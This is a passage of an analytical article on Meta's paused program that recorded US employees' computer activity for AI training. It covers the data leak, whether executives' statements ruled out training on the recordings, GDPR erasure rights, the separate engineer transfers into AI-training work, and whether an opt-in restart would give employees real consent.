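Meta probably kept at least some of the data. Kasriel told staff that the company had enough data to assess the tool's long-term value, which suggests it wasn't about to erase that data. The investigators also needed the exposed tables to work out what had been in them, which is a good reason to keep the tables for a few weeks, but not indefinitely.

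To delete the collection, Meta would have to erase the original recordings and every copy of them. The data that ended up in the wrong place was a transformed copy, and other researchers may have made their own. The failure of Meta's first fix suggests that finding them all may not be easy.

Deleting one person's data could be even harder. Meta had told staff that it would separate the recordings from information identifying the employee, and so could not look up anyone's records. By that account, Meta could still erase the whole collection, but this privacy measure had removed employees' most obvious remedy after a leak, which was to have their own recordings deleted.

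If Meta had trained a model on the recordings, deleting them would not remove what the model had learned. The US Federal Trade Commission addressed this problem in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete certain data and the facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. No regulator is known to have asked Meta for anything similar over MCI.

### Whether Meta trained a model on the data

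At the 2 July town hall, Bosworth said that a review of the incident indicated "no employee data was included in AI training". The quoted words are Paul and Rozen's paraphrase, so his exact wording isn't public. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment that day.

Bosworth's statement could mean that no MCI data had gone into any model, or only that none of the exposed data had. Suppose Meta had trained a model in May on 60 million recorded actions from its original, restricted tables, and a researcher had then copied another 10 million into tables that the whole company could read. If no model ever used that copy, the statement would be true only in the second sense.

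The narrower meaning fits the kind of review he was describing. People investigating a leak trace where the data went, so they would want to know whether it had reached a model. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a chatbot could have repeated private conversations even after Meta had locked the tables. Investigators could find out whether the leaked data had reached a model without checking every one Meta had trained since April.

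Zuckerberg's remarks on 30 April also support the narrower meaning. Only nine days after staff learned of the program, he told employees that Meta was feeding "a very large amount of content" into the model. If no MCI data had gone into training by July, he was either describing a plan as if it had already begun or talking about something other than these recordings.

The broader meaning is still possible. Two months is not long, and raw recordings need a lot of preparation before a model can learn from them. The researcher who misplaced the data was working on it after collection, so Meta may still have been preparing it. Kasriel's remark about assessing the tool's value also fits, because the direct way to assess training data is to train a model with and without it, and Meta may not have started doing that.

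Bosworth may also have used "employee data" to mean only information that identifies someone. In that case, Meta could have trained on recordings with the names removed and still told staff that it had used no employee data. Employees worried about what was on their screens would find that much less reassuring.

Business Standard, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, wrote on 15 September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained models on it. This suggests that Bosworth did not plainly rule out all training use in July, though Business Insider may not have known about his remark, or may have wanted an answer that also covered the months since.

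The narrower meaning seems somewhat more likely, mostly because of what a leak investigation would normally examine. If the broader meaning is correct, Meta recorded much of its US workforce for two months and had not trained a model on any of the data by 2 July. In that case, Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released a week later, almost certainly did not benefit from MCI.

On either reading, Bosworth's statement covers only the period up to 2 July, and the review he was reporting on was unfinished. Meta paused collecting data but announced no ban on training with the data it already had, so it could have used the stored recordings in August without breaking any known commitment.

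### Employees abroad

Meta never installed MCI on laptops outside the United States. Platformer said European privacy law and worker protections prevented such invasive tracking. The tool could still capture emails and messages that people abroad sent to American colleagues, but this should have ended when the American laptops stopped recording.

An employee in Dublin whose messages were captured before the pause had no pop-up to refuse and no pause button, and she may not know which of her messages appeared on a recorded screen. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to ask for their data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. It largely exempts a company from these requests if the company can show that it cannot tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies information that identifies the data. The Dublin employee might be able to do that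 by giving Meta the wording of a message and the time she sent it. Whether anyone has tried this with MCI is unknown.

### The separate "Draft"

Meta also retreated that week from forcing staff to transfer into AI-training work, a separate effort that some coverage could easily lead readers to confuse with MCI. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into its Applied AI unit. Most learned of the move from an unexpected email, and their only alternative was to leave the company. Their job was to write coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve.

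By 25 June, Meta had told these employees in a memo, which Business Insider reported first, that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help. A spokesperson said this gave people more flexibility. The new policy did not depend on the MCI pause, and anyone who chose to stay could keep writing problems for the models.

Until 22 June, an engineer in the unit whose laptop was tracked would have supplied Meta with both problems written for its models and recordings of ordinary work. After that, the engineer would have supplied only the problems.

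The State of AI argues that letting engineers leave doesn't solve the shortage that led to the transfers, because models need new problems that are too hard for them and have never appeared online. That is probably right for the hardest coding work, but it is a weaker argument for bringing back MCI, since AI-generated demonstrations have worked well for ordinary computer use.

### Meta's terms for a restart

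Meta's leaders have mentioned three conditions for restarting the program. Bosworth said the review would have to finish first and the program would then be opt-in. WIRED reports that Kasriel said MCI would stay off until Meta was confident in its safeguards. These statements don't commit Meta to restarting, and Bosworth spoke only of what would happen if it did.

The condition about safeguards is hard to check because Meta alone decides when it is confident in them. Kasriel expressed the same confidence less than three weeks before the leak came out, so employees have little reason to accept Meta's confidence as proof that another leak won't happen.

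A stricter condition would be a test that the program could fail. For example, Meta could require every table made from MCI data to keep the access list of the original, and ask engineers outside the project to try opening them. If any succeeded, the program would stay off. Meta may have such a test internally, but it has not announced one.

Meta has also not announced a restart date, a security standard, an outside audit or rules for deleting recordings. On 22 June, Bosworth told employees that Meta would share findings from the incident, according to WIRED. His 2 July remark about training shared one such finding, but no full account has become public, although employees may have seen more than outsiders.

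The opt-in promise has gaps. MCI had recorded contingent workers as well as full-time employees, and the reported remarks leave unclear whether both would get the choice, or what would happen to the recordings Meta made between April and June, when recording was the default. Bosworth told the town hall that "it is not an issue" for people who were not comfortable taking part. That may be true of a future program, but Meta could still have two months of earlier recordings of someone who declines in 2027.

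Opt-in would still be a substantial change from the June rules, which required employees who wanted to stay out entirely to apply for an exemption. The Next Web reports that Kasriel's memo gave no criteria for approving exemptions. Under opt-in, Meta would have to ask employees for permission and would not record anyone who ignored the request.

### What opt-in would do to the data

Bosworth said that people who were comfortable with the program could contribute to a "great human survey", but surveys that rely on volunteers often misrepresent people who don't volunteer.

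Consider a purely hypothetical company with 1,000 employees that switches from recording everyone to recording only those who agree:

| Group | Recorded before | Volunteers | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | 500 | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| Sales and support staff | 300 | 90 | 30% | 45% |
| Administrators | 150 | 48 | 15% | 24% |
| Lawyers and HR staff | 50 | 2 | 5% | 1% |
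| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The company loses 80% of its recordings. Engineers go from half the group to less than a third, and lawyers and HR staff, who routinely handle other people's confidential information, almost disappear from it.

If the 50 best engineers volunteered at the same rate as the other engineers, only six of them would take part. At five hours of recordings per person per day, Meta would go from 250 hours a day of its best engineers' work to 30. The best engineers might be more willing than average because they like the research, or less willing because they can refuse without worrying about their jobs, and Meta could only find out by asking them.

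This weakens Zuckerberg's case for recording staff, since the volunteers may be neither typical of Meta's employees nor its strongest engineers. Meta could still say it was learning from some very capable people, but so could AI firms that hire experts to make training data.

Losing four-fifths of the recordings might matter less than it sounds, because Bosworth's standard puts variety above volume. The hypothetical company can probably spare many of the 440 missing engineers if they used the same tools in much the same way. Losing the 48 lawyers and HR staff would matter more, because the company has hardly any other recordings of their work, and opt-in can remove whole kinds of work from the data.

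Meta could correct some of this by inviting particular people. It could also stop accepting recordings of common tasks once it had enough and pay a bonus for rarer ones. But bonuses would make the recordings more expensive and the choice to be recorded less free for anyone who needed the money.

Volunteers might give Meta fewer but better recordings. Before starting a task, a volunteer could type a sentence about what she is trying to do, which MCI's logs would not normally include. She could also mark an abandoned attempt as a mistake or explain why she opened a particular file. An employee who resents the tool has little reason to help in these ways and has an incentive to do any interesting work on another device.

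### Whether employees could refuse freely

#### The case for opt-in

The petitioners' central objection was lack of consent. WIRED describes a widely shared note in which an engineer called it an invasion of privacy, and exploitation, to have their screen scraped for training data without consent. Giving employees a real choice would answer the petitioners' central objection and most of the engineer's complaint. Many Meta engineers understand keystroke logs and data warehouses better than almost anyone else a company could ask, and some may find the project interesting, so it would be patronizing to tell them they can't agree to it.

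The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing harm. It therefore thinks employers should not rely on consent for most uses of staff data.

The board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew will film in one part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming.

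An opt-in version of MCI could look a lot like this, since a person who declined would carry on working. But the film crew's employer has no obvious reason to care who says no, whereas Meta's leaders had called agents the future of the company and had just laid off a tenth of its workforce. Zuckerberg said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, but some workers were skeptical, according to Paul and Rozen. An employee who shared those doubts might volunteer just to look cooperative.

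Meta could reduce this pressure by hiding the list of volunteers from managers, keeping participation out of performance reviews, and barring teams from setting sign-up targets. None of these measures would be expensive, and without them an invitation from a vice president could feel like an instruction. Employees picked for the Applied AI transfers also had a choice, but only between joining and leaving the company.

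Contingent workers would have the least freedom to refuse. Platformer notes that automated systems closely monitored the contractors who moderated Facebook's content, and that these contractors could lose their jobs over just a few errors. Someone in that position might reasonably decide not to risk refusing.

#### Other people on the screen

Consent from the laptop's owner doesn't cover everyone whose words appear on it. Suppose an engineer in California volunteers, then opens a message in which a colleague in Dublin says she will be away for surgery. The recording would include the colleague's sensitive information without her consent.

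According to The Next Web, privacy lawyers had already warned that the tool might collect European employees' data in ways that conflict with the GDPR. Requiring U.S. employees to opt in would reduce the number of screens on which this could happen but would not remove the problem. Meta would have to exclude messages from people who had not agreed, perhaps by leaving email and chat out of the recordings. It would then lose some of the context that explains why people do what they do at work.

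Bringing MCI to Europe on an opt-in basis would be harder still. Besides the doubts about employees' consent, Meta would face the GDPR's rule that people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. They can then generally ask the company to erase their data if it has no other legal basis for keeping it. To do so, Meta would need to know which recordings came from whom, but it told American staff it was removing that link. In the United States, where employees have few legal protections against monitoring, opt-in would depend mainly on Meta's promise.

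#### Individual choice and shared effects

Making the program opt-in also does little for employees who feared they were training their replacements. If 60 engineers volunteer and their recordings help Meta build an agent that does the work of 500, the other 440 are affected even though they didn't volunteer. Bosworth said the program would not be an issue for people who stayed out, which is true of their privacy but not necessarily of their jobs.

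In *The Future of Workers and AI*, Microsoft researcher Mary Gray treats this as a matter for workers as a group. She calls data about people's work the most valuable bargaining chip they could get, and wants workers to help decide what AI tools are for and which data train them. At Meta, that could mean employees trading their recordings for limits on how the company uses agents. With an individual opt-in, employees control recording on their own laptops but have no say in what Meta builds with everyone else's data.

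This argument is reasonable, though accepting it would mean holding Meta to a higher standard than most employers that automate work. Companies routinely introduce software that eliminates jobs without asking the staff who hold them. MCI differed because the staff supplied the training data, which gave them some leverage as long as they could withhold it. Opt-in would give individual employees that leverage, but they would have to organize to make much use of it.

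### The demand to cancel MCI

The petitioners, who numbered more than 1,800 employees according to Business Standard, wanted Meta to end the program permanently. The program's opponents held to that demand after the June concessions, but that was before the pause and before Bosworth promised to make the program opt-in. No outlet has reported whether they would now accept a voluntary version.

The signatories demanded in writing that Meta collect no computer-use data from employees for AI training, which rules out even a voluntary program. But some objected mainly to the lack of consent and might accept a program they could ignore. Others worried about leaks, the collection of other people's data or their own jobs, and they would still have grounds to oppose it.

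### Where the program stood in December 2026

Business Insider reported that MCI was still suspended two months after Meta halted it, according to a mid-September summary in Business Standard. The last direct report on the program's status therefore dates from about late August. By 5 December, no outlet had reported a restart, an opt-in trial or a permanent cancellation.

A secret restart seems unlikely because Meta would have to invite employees to take part, and staff have leaked almost every other development in the program, often within hours. A quiet cancellation is easier to imagine, since Meta could abandon MCI by never turning it back on. By early December the pause had lasted 166 days, compared with about 62 days for the program.
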